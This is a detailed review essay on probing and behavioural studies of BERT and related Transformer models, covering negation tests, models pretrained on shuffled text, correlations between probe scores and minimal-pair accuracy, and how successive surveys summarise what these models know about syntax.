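Ettinger (2020), in *What BERT Is Not*, took her sentences from experiments on human readers. For the negation test, she compared the probabilities of "bird" and "tree" in "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". She also used sentences from a later experiment, which contrasted statements that people might naturally make (quitting smoking is or isn't very difficult) with less natural ones (vitamins are or aren't very good). The table shows how often the true completion had the higher probability:

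| Sentences | Without "not", base / large | With "not", base / large |
|---|---|---|
| Simple categories | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Natural statements | 62.5% / 75% | 87.5% / 100% |
| Less natural statements | 75% / 75% | 0% / 0% |

BERT was right on every simple sentence without "not" and wrong on every one with it. It appears to do much better on the natural statements, but the last two rows together come from only 16 base sentences. BERT-large's five most probable words included both "difficult" and "easy" after both "quitting is very" and "quitting isn't very". Ettinger thinks BERT succeeds on the natural statements because similar ones are more frequent in its training text.

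People have a related weakness with negation. About 400 milliseconds after a word appears, scalp electrodes pick up a response that indicates how expected the word was. In the original experiment, it indicated that readers expected "bird" more than "tree" even after "A robin is not a".

BERT did better when Ettinger reversed the roles of two people. For example, "served" fits "which customer the waitress had ___" but not "which waitress the customer had ___". BERT-base gave the verb a higher probability in the order it fits in 75% of cases, and BERT-large in 86.4%. But the differences in probability were often tiny, and when Ettinger required a difference of more than 0.01, the scores fell to 31.8% and 43.2%. When people were asked to fill the gap, the share who chose the verb differed by 0.233 on average between the two orders.

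Ettinger also tested BERT on 34 two-sentence passages in which the first sentence sets up the last word of the second. In one, a man can't get red colour off his face after a kiss and asks the woman to stop wearing "lipstick". BERT-base and BERT-large each had the expected word among their top five predictions 52.9% of the time. When Ettinger shuffled the words of the first sentence, this fell to 36.1% for BERT-base and 39.2% for BERT-large.

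In the role sentences, replacing the object with a generic word lowered BERT-large's top-five accuracy from 37.5% to 18.2%, but BERT-base's only from 27.3% to 26.1%. Rogers and colleagues' summary, that such damage to the input left BERT's predictions unchanged, is therefore too strong, although it roughly describes BERT-base on the role sentences. In the other cases, the damage lowered accuracy, although BERT still predicted some words correctly because one distinctive word was enough, such as "touchdown" for "football".

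Goldberg's and Ettinger's results are compatible because predicting agreement is different from predicting truth. Almost every present-tense English clause trains BERT on agreement, which helps it predict a missing verb. "Not" helps much less in predicting a noun, because nearly any noun can follow "A robin is not a" and writers rarely state obvious negatives such as "A robin is not a tree". Ettinger similarly argues that language models learn whatever cues help prediction, and that negation often doesn't help.

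In the NPI study, BERT usually preferred "not" to a neutral word when an NPI needed a licensor. So BERT connects "not" with NPIs, but doesn't use it to choose between "bird" and "tree". A general claim that BERT does or doesn't understand negation would miss this difference.

### Training on shuffled text

To compare probes with behaviour directly, researchers need to run both kinds of test on the same models, preferably including some that ought to fail. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, produced such models by training RoBERTa on the same kind of text as BERT after changing the order of the words.

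Sinha and colleagues trained one model on sentences shuffled so that no word kept its place, and others on shuffled sentences in which some runs of two, three or four words stayed together. They trained a baseline model on words drawn at random from the whole corpus according to their frequency, so it couldn't learn which words tend to occur together. Another model used normal text but had no position vectors, so it had no access to word order. They trained each version three times.

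They then fine-tuned the models on unshuffled examples of standard language tasks. The model trained on fully shuffled text was only 3.3 points less accurate on average than the one trained on natural text. It did fairly well even on PAWS, a set of paraphrase questions in which swapping two words can change the answer.

For the trained probes, Sinha and colleagues used dependency parsing, with both linear and non-linear probes in the style of Pareto probing. For the behavioural tests, they used the same three sources of agreement sentences as Goldberg. All scores are percentages, and guessing gives 50% on agreement:

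| Training text | PAWS | Parsing, non-linear probe | Parsing, linear probe | Agreement, Wikipedia | Agreement, constructed | Agreement, meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 94.5 | 80.4 | 66.3 | 91.2 | 88.1 | 68.7 |
| Shuffled, runs of four kept | 94.3 | 78.0 | 65.6 | 66.9 | 70.7 | 69.5 |
| Shuffled completely | 89.7 | 69.3 | 56.2 | 59.0 | 70.7 | 68.1 |
| Random words | 58.6 | 74.2 | 65.7 | 65.4 | 50.1 | 60.9 |

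The model trained on shuffled text that kept runs of four words together scores 2.4 points lower than the normal model on the non-linear parsing probe, but 24.3 points lower on agreement in Wikipedia sentences. Someone with only the probe scores would think this model had learned nearly as much syntax as the normal one. On the linear probe, the normal model and the one trained only on random words have almost the same score, though the random-word model's score varied a lot between training runs (a standard deviation of 7.35).

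The meaningless sentences show no such gap, but they are a poor test of it because even the normal model scored only 68.7% on them, with a standard deviation of 11.6. Sinha and colleagues balanced the singular and plural verbs in this set and the Wikipedia set, because both had contained more singular verbs, which would have raised the score of a model that simply favours them.

"Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis: Order Word Matters Pre-training for Little" (Sinha et al., 2021) explains the good results on language tasks by proposing that pretraining mostly teaches which words occur together, which is a useful starting point for fine-tuning. The paper sees little need to suppose that BERT rediscovers the classical NLP pipeline. It also allows that the tasks and probes may be too easy.

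Not all the trained probes missed the damage. Sinha and colleagues also ran the ten probing tasks of Conneau and colleagues. These are four of the results:

| Probing task | Natural | Shuffled completely | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of main verb | 87.8% | 87.9% | 68.5% |
| Number of subject | 85.1% | 83.5% | 71.3% |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 81.8% | 58.4% | 57.4% |
| Two clauses swapped | 70.9% | 57.0% | 56.3% |

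A probe can often predict tense from the words alone, but it needs information about word order to detect swapped words. On that task, the shuffled model did barely better than the random-word model. So a trained probe can show that a model lacks certain knowledge, but only if predicting the labels requires that knowledge.

The parsing labels depend at least partly on word order, yet the parsing probe missed much of the damage from shuffling. One likely reason is that the probe was trained on 12,543 correctly ordered sentences with their parse trees. Models trained on shuffled text still have position vectors, so a probe can learn English word order from those sentences. The agreement test gives the models no such training, and they have learned to predict words largely without regard to order.

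Sinha and colleagues' fine-tuning results support this. When they also shuffled the fine-tuning examples, accuracy on normal sentences fell noticeably for most tasks, which suggests that the models pretrained on shuffled text had been learning about word order from the normal fine-tuning examples.

### What the shuffled models still know

Sinha and colleagues found that the shuffled model did far better with position vectors than a model without them, but they didn't explain why positions would matter in randomly ordered text. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, examined the same models and found that the text wasn't completely shuffled.

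Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them into pieces, so the two pieces of "flightless" always stayed next to each other in the right order. The model could learn from this that neighbouring positions belong together. Short sentences also tend to keep some of their original word pairs by chance when shuffled.

Ravishankar and colleagues trained small models to separate these effects. When they shuffled the pieces instead of the words, the position vectors still formed a pattern, though a weaker one. The pattern disappeared when they drew words at random from the whole corpus and kept only the sentence lengths, but it returned when they drew the words for short and long sentences from two different distributions. Some words are more common in short sentences, so a word can be a clue to how far away the end of the sentence is.

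One linear probe, trained on the last layer of each full-sized model, received the vectors of two words from a normal sentence and had to decide which came first. With 10,000 training examples, it was 80.4% accurate on the natural model, 71.8% on the fully shuffled one and 50.2%, about chance, on the model without position vectors. That model's vectors also identify the words, so the probe's success with the shuffled model isn't just due to learning that some words usually come early.

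Ravishankar and colleagues take this to mean that shuffled models hold a lot of information about natural word order. However, the models received the test sentences in their normal order, with a position vector for each word. The probe can succeed if a model just passes those positions on, even if it hasn't learned that English puts subjects before verbs. The test didn't include an untrained RoBERTa with position vectors, which would have been a useful comparison.

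The other half of their reply is about tasks. They fine-tuned the models on a harder set:

| Task | Natural | Shuffled completely | No position vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible causes and effects (COPA) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| Reading comprehension (ReCoRD, F1) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| Pronouns (Winograd schemas) | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Pronouns (WinoGrande) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |

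Shuffling lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points on six of the eight tasks and by 1.75 on the other two. Scores fell most on reading comprehension and pronouns. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", "he" is equally likely to be either man unless word order shows who did the explaining. On the Winograd schemas, the shuffled model did no better than the model without position information. ReCoRD and WinoGrande had been filtered to remove examples that a model could solve with simpler clues.

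Ravishankar and colleagues also looked again at the parsing probe, using Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe and sorting the links by length. The shuffled model came closest to the natural one on links between neighbouring words and did worse on longer links. As with the structural probe, a good average therefore partly reflects how many links in ordinary text are short.

Both papers find that the standard tasks require little knowledge of word order and that position vectors matter a great deal. They disagree about how much fine-tuning can make up for a lack of word order in pretraining. Sinha and colleagues wrote that order in pretraining doesn't matter if a model can learn it later, but the pronoun tasks are good evidence that this isn't true in general.

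Others have asked whether word order carries much information. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a language model to guess the most likely order of a jumbled sentence. With the words in the guessed order, performance on the standard tasks fell little or not at all. Sinha and colleagues had anticipated this point and replied that syntax concerns the actual order of a sentence, which may not be the likely one, as in "The man bit the dog". *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) tested the original shuffled models on word analogies and again found only slight differences between most of them and the natural model. It adds that the proposed explanations have not been widely validated.

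All these experiments used RoBERTa, and none shows that BERT lacks syntax. The agreement tests show that a model learns something from ordered text that it doesn't learn from shuffled text. But a high parsing score from a trained probe is weak evidence of this learning unless the same probe scores clearly lower on a model that was never trained on natural sentences.

### Probes and minimal pairs in 32 models

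If probes measure syntactic knowledge, models with higher probe scores should make better grammatical choices. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one process text from left to right, including GPT-2, Llama and Pythia models. Seven are encoders like BERT, though not BERT itself, and four are T5 models, which combine an encoder and a decoder.

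Agarwal and colleagues measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of English minimal pairs published in 2020. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, generated by programs from templates, and covers 13 phenomena such as subject-verb agreement and NPI licensing. The scoring is gradient, but encoders don't produce a probability for a whole sentence, so the researchers instead masked each word in turn and added up the words' scores.

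They trained three syntax probes on parsed news text. One was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. The second was a variant that may only rotate the vectors and rescale their components, and the third had to pick each word's parent. For each model, they took the layer where the probe did best and applied the probe to BLiMP's acceptable sentences. They then fitted a line through the 32 models:

$$\text{BLiMP accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{probe score}.$$

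| Probe | Slope $\beta_1$ | $p$ | Adjusted $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotation and rescaling | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Parent of each word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that models scoring 10 points higher on the probe score, on average, 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The adjusted $R^2$ is roughly the share of the variation in BLiMP scores between models that the line explains, and even for the best probe it is only about 5%. None of the slopes is statistically significant.

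Agarwal and colleagues then analysed each of the 13 phenomena separately. Only anaphor agreement, which concerns words like "herself", showed a significant link, and only with the first two probes (adjusted $R^2$ of 0.268 and 0.364). Subject-verb agreement showed no significant link, although it seems to depend directly on syntax.

The paper questions its one positive result because of a control probe. Models with better vectors in general might do well on both probes and BLiMP, so the control probe predicts a non-syntactic property, the distance between two words of the same part of speech in a set of static embeddings. Its scores predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, one of the 13 phenomena, with an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.299. A syntax probe could therefore match a phenomenon this well by accident too.

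Whole trees may be the wrong thing to compare, since most links in a sentence don't matter for a given pair. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the critical link joins "prints" to "aggravate". Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the structural probe found the critical link in four especially difficult sets, two on agreement and two on the link between a word like "who" and its gap. For most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40% to 60% of the pairs in three of the four sets.

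If the probe finds the link in 70% of sentences and the model chooses correctly in 60% of pairs, unrelated results would be both right or both wrong in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of cases. Agreement of about 54% is therefore not evidence that the two are connected.

Finally, Agarwal and colleagues compared sentences within each model. In only 8 of the 67 sets, at least five models had significantly better trees for the pairs they got right than for the pairs they got wrong. The researchers conclude that probing doesn't predict performance on targeted tests at all, and that such tests remain the gold standard. They state that they studied only English, that their three probes don't represent every kind of syntactic probe, and that they made no causal interventions.

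### Why the scores might not match

Probe scores may differ from the models' behaviour because probes find information that the models don't use. Amnesic probing and some of Tucker and colleagues' interventions gave examples of this. But other interventions showed that BERT does use grammatical number and clause boundaries for agreement, so unused information can't fully explain the mismatch.

Agarwal and colleagues justify leaving out interventions by saying that they found no correlation to follow up, but interventions could still have found an effect. If all 32 models relied on tree information to the same degree, removing it would hurt every one of them, and there would still be no correlation between probe scores and accuracy.

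Little variation between models could also hide a real relationship. Agarwal and colleagues note that BLiMP accuracies are not spread out enough for the parent probe to predict. The sample of 32 models is also small. The figures for the structural probe imply a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.57, so the true correlation could be zero or fairly strong. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because four of the models are versions of GPT-2 and five are versions of Llama. "Does not predict at all" therefore overstates this part of the evidence.

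The four difficult sets don't have this problem, because accuracy on them varied widely and each comparison used 236 to 972 pairs within one model. For these sets, a mismatch between the probe's labels and the test seems the better explanation. To choose "aggravate", a model has to identify "prints" as the subject and as plural, but the probe measures only whether it identifies the subject.

The timing differs as well. A left-to-right model computes the probability of "aggravate" from its vector for "vase", before it has read the verb. The probe measures the distance between the vectors for "prints" and "aggravate", but the vector for "aggravate" doesn't exist until the model has read that word. A model could find the right subject in time to choose the verb but fail to store the link in the verb's vector afterwards, or it could find the subject too late for the choice but still store the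 link. A probe on the vector for "vase", trained to predict whether the coming verb is plural, would be closer to what the test requires. Giulianelli and colleagues used probes of roughly this kind, and the probes' accuracy was associated with the model's choice of verb.

### When extractability does predict behaviour

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) started from a similar mismatch and reached a more favourable result. Probes can decode many linguistic features from pretrained models, yet the same models often rely on superficial clues after fine-tuning. Lovering and colleagues proposed that whether a fine-tuned model uses a feature depends on how easy the feature is to extract from the pretrained vectors and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain.

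Suppose a model has to learn which sentences are acceptable, and nearly all the unacceptable training sentences contain the word "often". The model can learn the grammatical rule, or it can learn to reject sentences containing "often". If "often" is much easier to extract from the vectors than the grammatical feature, the model will probably use it unless the data include enough sentences where the two rules give different answers. Fewer such sentences should be enough if the grammatical feature is nearly as easy to extract.

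*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarises the result as showing that these two factors predicted how much a feature influenced the model's decisions. The paper tested whether the same bias towards more extractable features appears when rewards replace labelled examples in fine-tuning, and found that it does.

*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa models on data that fitted a linguistic rule and a superficial rule equally well, then checked which rule the models had adopted. The models learned to represent linguistic features early in pretraining, but they needed far more text before they preferred them to superficial ones. In between, a probe would have found linguistic features that the models tended not to use when a superficial rule also fitted the data.

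These findings are compatible with those of Agarwal and colleagues because Lovering and colleagues compared features that compete within a model, while Agarwal and colleagues mostly compared one kind of score across models. Fine-tuning also resembles probing, since both train a classifier on labelled examples, starting from the same vectors. A feature that one classifier learns easily is likely to be easy for the other. A pretrained model assigns probabilities to "aggravate" and "aggravates" without such training, so there is less reason to expect a probe to predict those probabilities.

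## What the surveys conclude about BERT, and how

Most people who want to know what BERT represents will read a survey rather than hundreds of studies. Survey authors choose which studies to include and then decide what each one found. In a narrative review, they use their own judgement for both steps, while in a systematic review they set and publish rules for both.

### The picture in 2020

Rogers and colleagues wrote their primer, a narrative review, within about two years of BERT's release. On syntax, they contrasted the evidence from probes, recovered trees and agreement tests with Ettinger's results on negation and damaged sentences. They thought BERT probably doesn't need its syntactic knowledge for its tasks, partly because Glavaš and Vulić had found that extra training on parsing made little difference to BERT's performance on other tasks. But the extra training could also have made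 little difference if BERT relies on syntax and already knew enough of it for those tasks.

Rogers and colleagues found fewer studies of meaning than of syntax. In Ettinger's tests, BERT ranked "to tip a waiter" above "to tip a chef", and both above "to tip a robin", which suggests some knowledge of semantic roles. Probes for named entities score highly, yet replacing the names in a coreference task changed 85% of BERT's predictions. Rogers and colleagues infer that BERT has no general idea of a named entity. But both results could occur even if BERT has one, because a probe only needs to detect that "Disney" is an organisation, while a coreference prediction may also depend on what BERT associates with that name. BERT also represents decimal numbers poorly, partly because the tokenizer can split similar numbers into very different pieces.

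To test world knowledge, researchers had BERT fill in blanks in sentences such as "Cats like to chase ___". For some types of fact, BERT did about as well as systems that use a database of facts. It failed when it had to combine facts. For example, its answers were consistent with people being able to walk into houses and with houses being big, but it could not infer that houses are bigger than people. Some of its correct answers came from stereotypes, since it predicted that people with Italian-sounding names were Italian even when they weren't.

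In the primer, Rogers and colleagues agree with Clark and colleagues and with Htut and colleagues that no single attention head contains a whole syntax tree. One head could resolve coreference about as well as a rule-based system. But a 2019 study by Kovaleva and colleagues found that fewer than half the heads in fine-tuned versions of BERT had a pattern that might reflect linguistic relations. Much of the remaining attention went to special markers and punctuation. Rogers and colleagues conclude that attention weights don't directly encode syntactic structure. That conclusion is too strong if it applies to all the heads together, because Clark and colleagues correctly identified most words' parents in the syntax tree by combining heads.

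The primer by Rogers and colleagues reports a wide consensus that syntactic information is most prominent in BERT's middle layers, but conflicting evidence on chunking. Two studies placed chunking in the lower layers and a third in the middle. Rogers and colleagues note that the three used different tasks. The results also conflict because Tenney, Das and Pavlick measured where scores improve, while Liu and colleagues measured where they peak. The primer was also early to question Jawahar and colleagues' claim that semantic features are in the top layers, since only one of their semantic tasks peaked there.

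Rogers and colleagues warn that different probing methods can lead to "complementary or even contradictory conclusions", citing the NPI study by Warstadt and colleagues.

### What later work changed

The biggest change between the surveys is in the evidence that BERT uses the linguistic information probes find. In 2020, Rogers and colleagues could cite an early version of amnesic probing but few other interventions on BERT. Later experiments showed that BERT uses grammatical number and the boundaries of relative clauses when it predicts a verb's form. Millière's 2024 review covers this work and a 2023 study by Hao and Linzen, which found that the prediction depends on a linear encoding of the subject's number. This information is mainly in the subject's vector in the early layers, spread over several words in the middle layers, and at the verb in the later layers. So the suggestion that BERT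 can do without syntax no longer holds for subject-verb agreement, although it may still hold for other predictions.

The idea that BERT works through the steps of a pipeline is now less certain, because the apparent order depends on context length and on the statistic used to measure it. The primer's warning about single methods and its conclusion about single attention heads have held up well.

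### Claims that grew in the retelling

A narrative review usually gives each study a sentence or two, and some of the uncertainty can get lost. For example, the primer overstates Ettinger's results on damaged sentences.

Belinkov wrote that control tasks and control functions are almost equivalent "both theoretically and empirically", citing Zhu and Rudzicz, but in their paper the two methods' rankings of probes were only weakly correlated. Millière wrote that perturbed masking recovers dependency trees with high accuracy and that these trees improve performance on other tasks. But the method beat a simple chain by only 7 to 9 points, and on opinion classification its trees improved on word positions alone by less than a point.

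In all three cases, the survey's claim is stronger than the original result supports. Three examples are too few to show how common this is, but they are a reason to check the original numbers before relying on a survey for a particular claim.

### Belinkov's advice to experimenters

Belinkov's 2022 review is about the probing method rather than BERT. He advises researchers to start by defining the model, its original task and training data, and the probing task, data and classifier. He also recommends reporting a lower and an upper bound for the score and using a control that suits the property, such as a control task for word properties or a control dataset for sentence properties.

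Belinkov doesn't expect every study to run every check, and the choice of further checks depends on the question. If a researcher wants to claim that layer 8 makes it easy to extract whether the subject is singular or plural, 90% accuracy isn't enough. Belinkov's advice would be to measure the probe's complexity as well, for example with description length. If the claim is that BERT uses this information, the researcher has to intervene in the model. Belinkov also recommends methods without a trained probe where possible.

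He raises two problems that better probes can't solve. The first is that researchers often compare models trained on different data, so they can't tell whether a difference comes from the architecture or the data. He found few experiments that varied only the training data. In one, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that models need less text to encode syntactic and semantic properties than to encode commonsense knowledge.

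Probing also requires someone to choose the property in advance, which restricts it to properties that linguists have already annotated, often only in English. Michael, Botha and Tenney tried to relax this restriction in 2020 with a probe that forms its own categories. Its categories included some that linguists already use, such as whether something is a person, and others that standard datasets don't label.

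Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to justify, but that good controls allow relative claims, for example that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another. He also found few cases where probing had helped build a better model. In one, engineers redesigned a question-answering system so that its lower layers process the question and the passage separately, based on evidence that lower layers deal mostly with local relations.

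### Narrative reviews after the primer

In a review of language models for linguists and philosophers, Millière describes the early work on BERT as "converging evidence" that a broad range of syntactic information can be decoded from the model. He repeats the usual cautions that the model may not use this information and that the probe may have learned the task by itself.

He then takes a stricter standard from philosophy, under which a pattern of activity represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, the system uses that information, and the system can get the feature wrong. A probe can test the first condition, and removing the information can test the second. To test the third, researchers correct the pattern in cases where the model has made a mistake and see whether its output improves.

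Some of the evidence on BERT can be sorted by these conditions. Phrase boundaries clearly meet only the first, at least at the last layer, since removing information about them hardly affected the words BERT predicted. Grammatical number also meets the second. Relative-clause boundaries have the strongest evidence for all three, because a false signal about them produced more agreement errors, and a correct signal made errors less likely in sentences that BERT had got wrong.

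A narrative review can also explain why two studies disagree, whereas a simple tally would only record one failure and one success. Lakretz and colleagues found that Transformer models did worse than chance on some nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are...", and concluded that the models lack part of human competence. Millière points out that the people in the comparison had received examples and feedback, while the models had not. When Lampinen gave a larger model a few examples, it did better than people.

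*Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues, 2025) covers more areas of linguistics and more languages. It reviews 160 works on syntax, morphology, word meaning and discourse, with an emphasis on models' internal representations, and leaves out models specialised for a particular application. Like the primer, it places much of the syntactic information in the middle layers. It also reports that specialised attention heads and groups of neurons encode some syntactic relations.

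Attention has moved away from BERT. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes that earlier surveys focused mainly on encoders like BERT, and that the success of left-to-right models prompted new kinds of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, covers probing as one of several methods, alongside the analysis of neurons and circuits.

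### Holmes: running the probes again

Researchers can run the same tests on many models instead of comparing published scores from different probes and datasets. Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) built *Holmes* for this purpose, a benchmark that trains classifiers on models' internal representations. An earlier version of the paper, *Holmes Benchmark Linguistic Knowledge in Language Models*, drew on more than 250 probing studies and included more than 200 datasets. It argued for probing on the grounds that prompt-based tests also measure how well a model follows instructions.

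Waldis and colleagues found that a model's architecture and instruction tuning (extra training in following instructions) both affect its scores, most clearly in morphology and syntax. According to *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025), they also found that morphology scores correlated highly with results on reasoning tasks. Better models may simply do better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that morphology helps a model reason.

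A smaller version, FlashHolmes, needs less computation and ranks models almost the same way. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) describes it as nearly 200 datasets for 66 tasks, divided into morphology (19), syntax (75), semantics (67), discourse (28) and reasoning (19). These numbers add up to 208, so they probably count datasets rather than tasks. Syntax and semantics make up more than two thirds of the total, so an average over all the datasets would mostly reflect those two.

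Holmes removes one source of contradictions by testing every model on the same data. But it is still a set of probes, so it can't show whether models use what the probes find.

### Counting 337 articles

Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, systematically reviewed the literature on syntax. They searched Google Scholar and followed references to and from six earlier reviews, including those of Millière and of López-Otal and colleagues. They class all six as narrative, although López-Otal and colleagues call theirs systematic. The search covered work up to the end of July 2025 and produced 636 candidates. Graichen and colleagues then excluded studies of recurrent networks and of encoder-decoder models, studies that did not test syntax, papers without experiments, and blog posts and theses. That left 337 articles with 3,074 individual results.

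They described each article with 32 variables, such as the models, languages and methods. They filled in 28 by hand and used AI tools to help with the other four. They checked every entry for two of those four. For the other two, they checked a sample of 50 articles, found the entries 97% and 93% accurate, and corrected the errors.

Graichen and colleagues did not have a second person code the articles independently, because they regard the variables as facts stated in each paper. This is reasonable for a model's name. But coders may disagree about whether a paper reports success or mixed results, and Graichen and colleagues say that the line between "middle" and "upper" layers is somewhat subjective.

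The field is narrow. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. (These shares seem to be based on 609 cases, counting each model once per study, rather than on all 3,074 results.) English is the only language in 69% of the articles. In 19% of the studies, researchers intervene in a model, and in the rest they only observe it.

The number of probing studies of bidirectional models, which include BERT, fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. Graichen and colleagues note that the drop followed Belinkov's review and think growing awareness of the method's limits may explain it. Researchers were also moving to left-to-right models at the time, which would have reduced the number anyway. Probing is still one of the two most frequent methods in the papers that Graichen and colleagues count as mechanistic, a category that includes any paper that studies a model's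 internal workings, even if it also uses probes.

Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Among the 56 that reported where probes did best, most named the middle layers. Graichen and colleagues add that these studies usually describe syntax as stronger in those layers, not as absent elsewhere. Of the 140 mechanistic papers, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge.

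### Phenomena that differ in behaviour but not in probing

For behavioural tests, Graichen and colleagues could compare actual scores. On the minimal pairs of BLiMP, the median accuracy was above 85% for every type of agreement, but below 75% for NPIs, quantifiers and several other phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning. They also analysed more than 1,500 scores from other tests in 113 languages, with a regression that takes account of the model and of how well-resourced each language is:

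| Phenomenon | Difference from average accuracy, in points | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech and other word properties | +12 | yes |
| Agreement | +11 | yes |
| Binding and coreference | +3 | no |
| Ellipsis and gaps | 0 | no |
| Dependencies and constituents | −4 | no |
| Hierarchical structure | −6 | yes |
| Argument structure | −9 | yes |
| Negation and NPIs | −9 | yes |

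The figure for agreement needs some caution, because 77% of the agreement scores come from one study.

Probing studies, by contrast, reported success at similar rates for all phenomena. Graichen and colleagues see this as further support for Agarwal and colleagues' view that probe success does not reliably measure how good a model's syntactic representations are or whether the model uses them.

That view may well be right, but this comparison is weak evidence for it, because the behavioural analysis uses percentages, while the probing analysis only records whether a study succeeded, had mixed results or failed. A probe that is 97% accurate on parts of speech and one that is 65% accurate on a harder property could both count as successes. If Graichen and colleagues had sorted the behavioural scores into the same categories, most of the differences between those scores would have disappeared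 too. Of the 368 BLiMP scores for separate phenomena, 360 were above the baseline, which would be a success rate of 98%.

### What 85% can show

The same coding limits what can be inferred from the main figure, 85%, because a study whose probe beats its baseline by 1 point counts as much as one whose probe beats it by 20. The figure might still have been 85% if BERT had contained half as much recoverable syntax.

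A probe's success also means little without a baseline, since probes on untrained networks can score well too. The review's two probing variables record the outcome and the best layer, but not whether the study compared the model with a random network or used a control task. The 337 articles do not include Hewitt and Liang's paper on control tasks or Voita and Titov's on description length, presumably because both studies used ELMo, a recurrent network. The count therefore omits some of the most useful evidence about what a probe score means.

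Graichen and colleagues acknowledge that publication bias may have raised the success rate, because researchers publish positive findings more often than negative ones. An 85% success rate means about 125 successes and 22 other results. If researchers had published every success but only a third of the other results, there would have been 66 other results, and the true rate would be 65%. For successes to be in the minority, more than four fifths of the other results would have to be unpublished. Publication bias could therefore explain a good part of the pattern, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

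Shared flaws are a more serious problem, because repeating a flawed test doesn't correct it. Many probing studies use the same news text, in which a probe can solve most part-of-speech items by remembering words from its training data. Many also study the same copy of BERT, since researchers usually download the released weights. Repeating a test on those weights can't show whether another training run would have produced the same representations. Even studies that disagree can share their material. Sinha and colleagues' study of models trained on shuffled text and the 2022 reply to it, *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, are both among the 337 and tested the same models.

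A more informative review would compare effect sizes, such as the gap between a trained and an untrained model with the same probe and data. This requires papers to report those numbers, but Graichen and colleagues found that reporting is often incomplete even for BLiMP, where only 11 of 25 papers gave scores for each phenomenon. They ask researchers to publish full results and agree on definitions.

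### Where the surveys agree and differ

All these reviews accept that researchers can recover syntactic information from models like BERT, and those that discuss probing as a method accept that this doesn't prove the models use the information. Several also report that syntactic information is clearest in the middle layers. But the reviews draw on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Graichen and colleagues checked the references of six earlier reviews, and the 337 articles they reviewed include most of the studies behind the primer's statements on syntax.

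The surveys differ more in their conclusions. Rogers and colleagues suspected that BERT makes little use of the syntactic knowledge it has. Millière thinks causal experiments provide preliminary evidence that language models represent syntactic features. Graichen and colleagues go further, saying the evidence suggests that Transformer models learn "a whole lot" about syntax. The conclusions differ partly because many of the causal experiments came after Rogers and colleagues' primer, and partly because Graichen and colleagues also rely on behavioural scores from newer and larger models.

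The surveys disagree on what counts as syntax. Graichen and colleagues count negation and negative polarity items (NPIs) as syntax, and models do relatively badly on both. Waldis and colleagues put NPIs under semantics and negation under reasoning. Low scores on these phenomena would therefore lower a model's result for syntax in one survey and for semantics or reasoning in the other.
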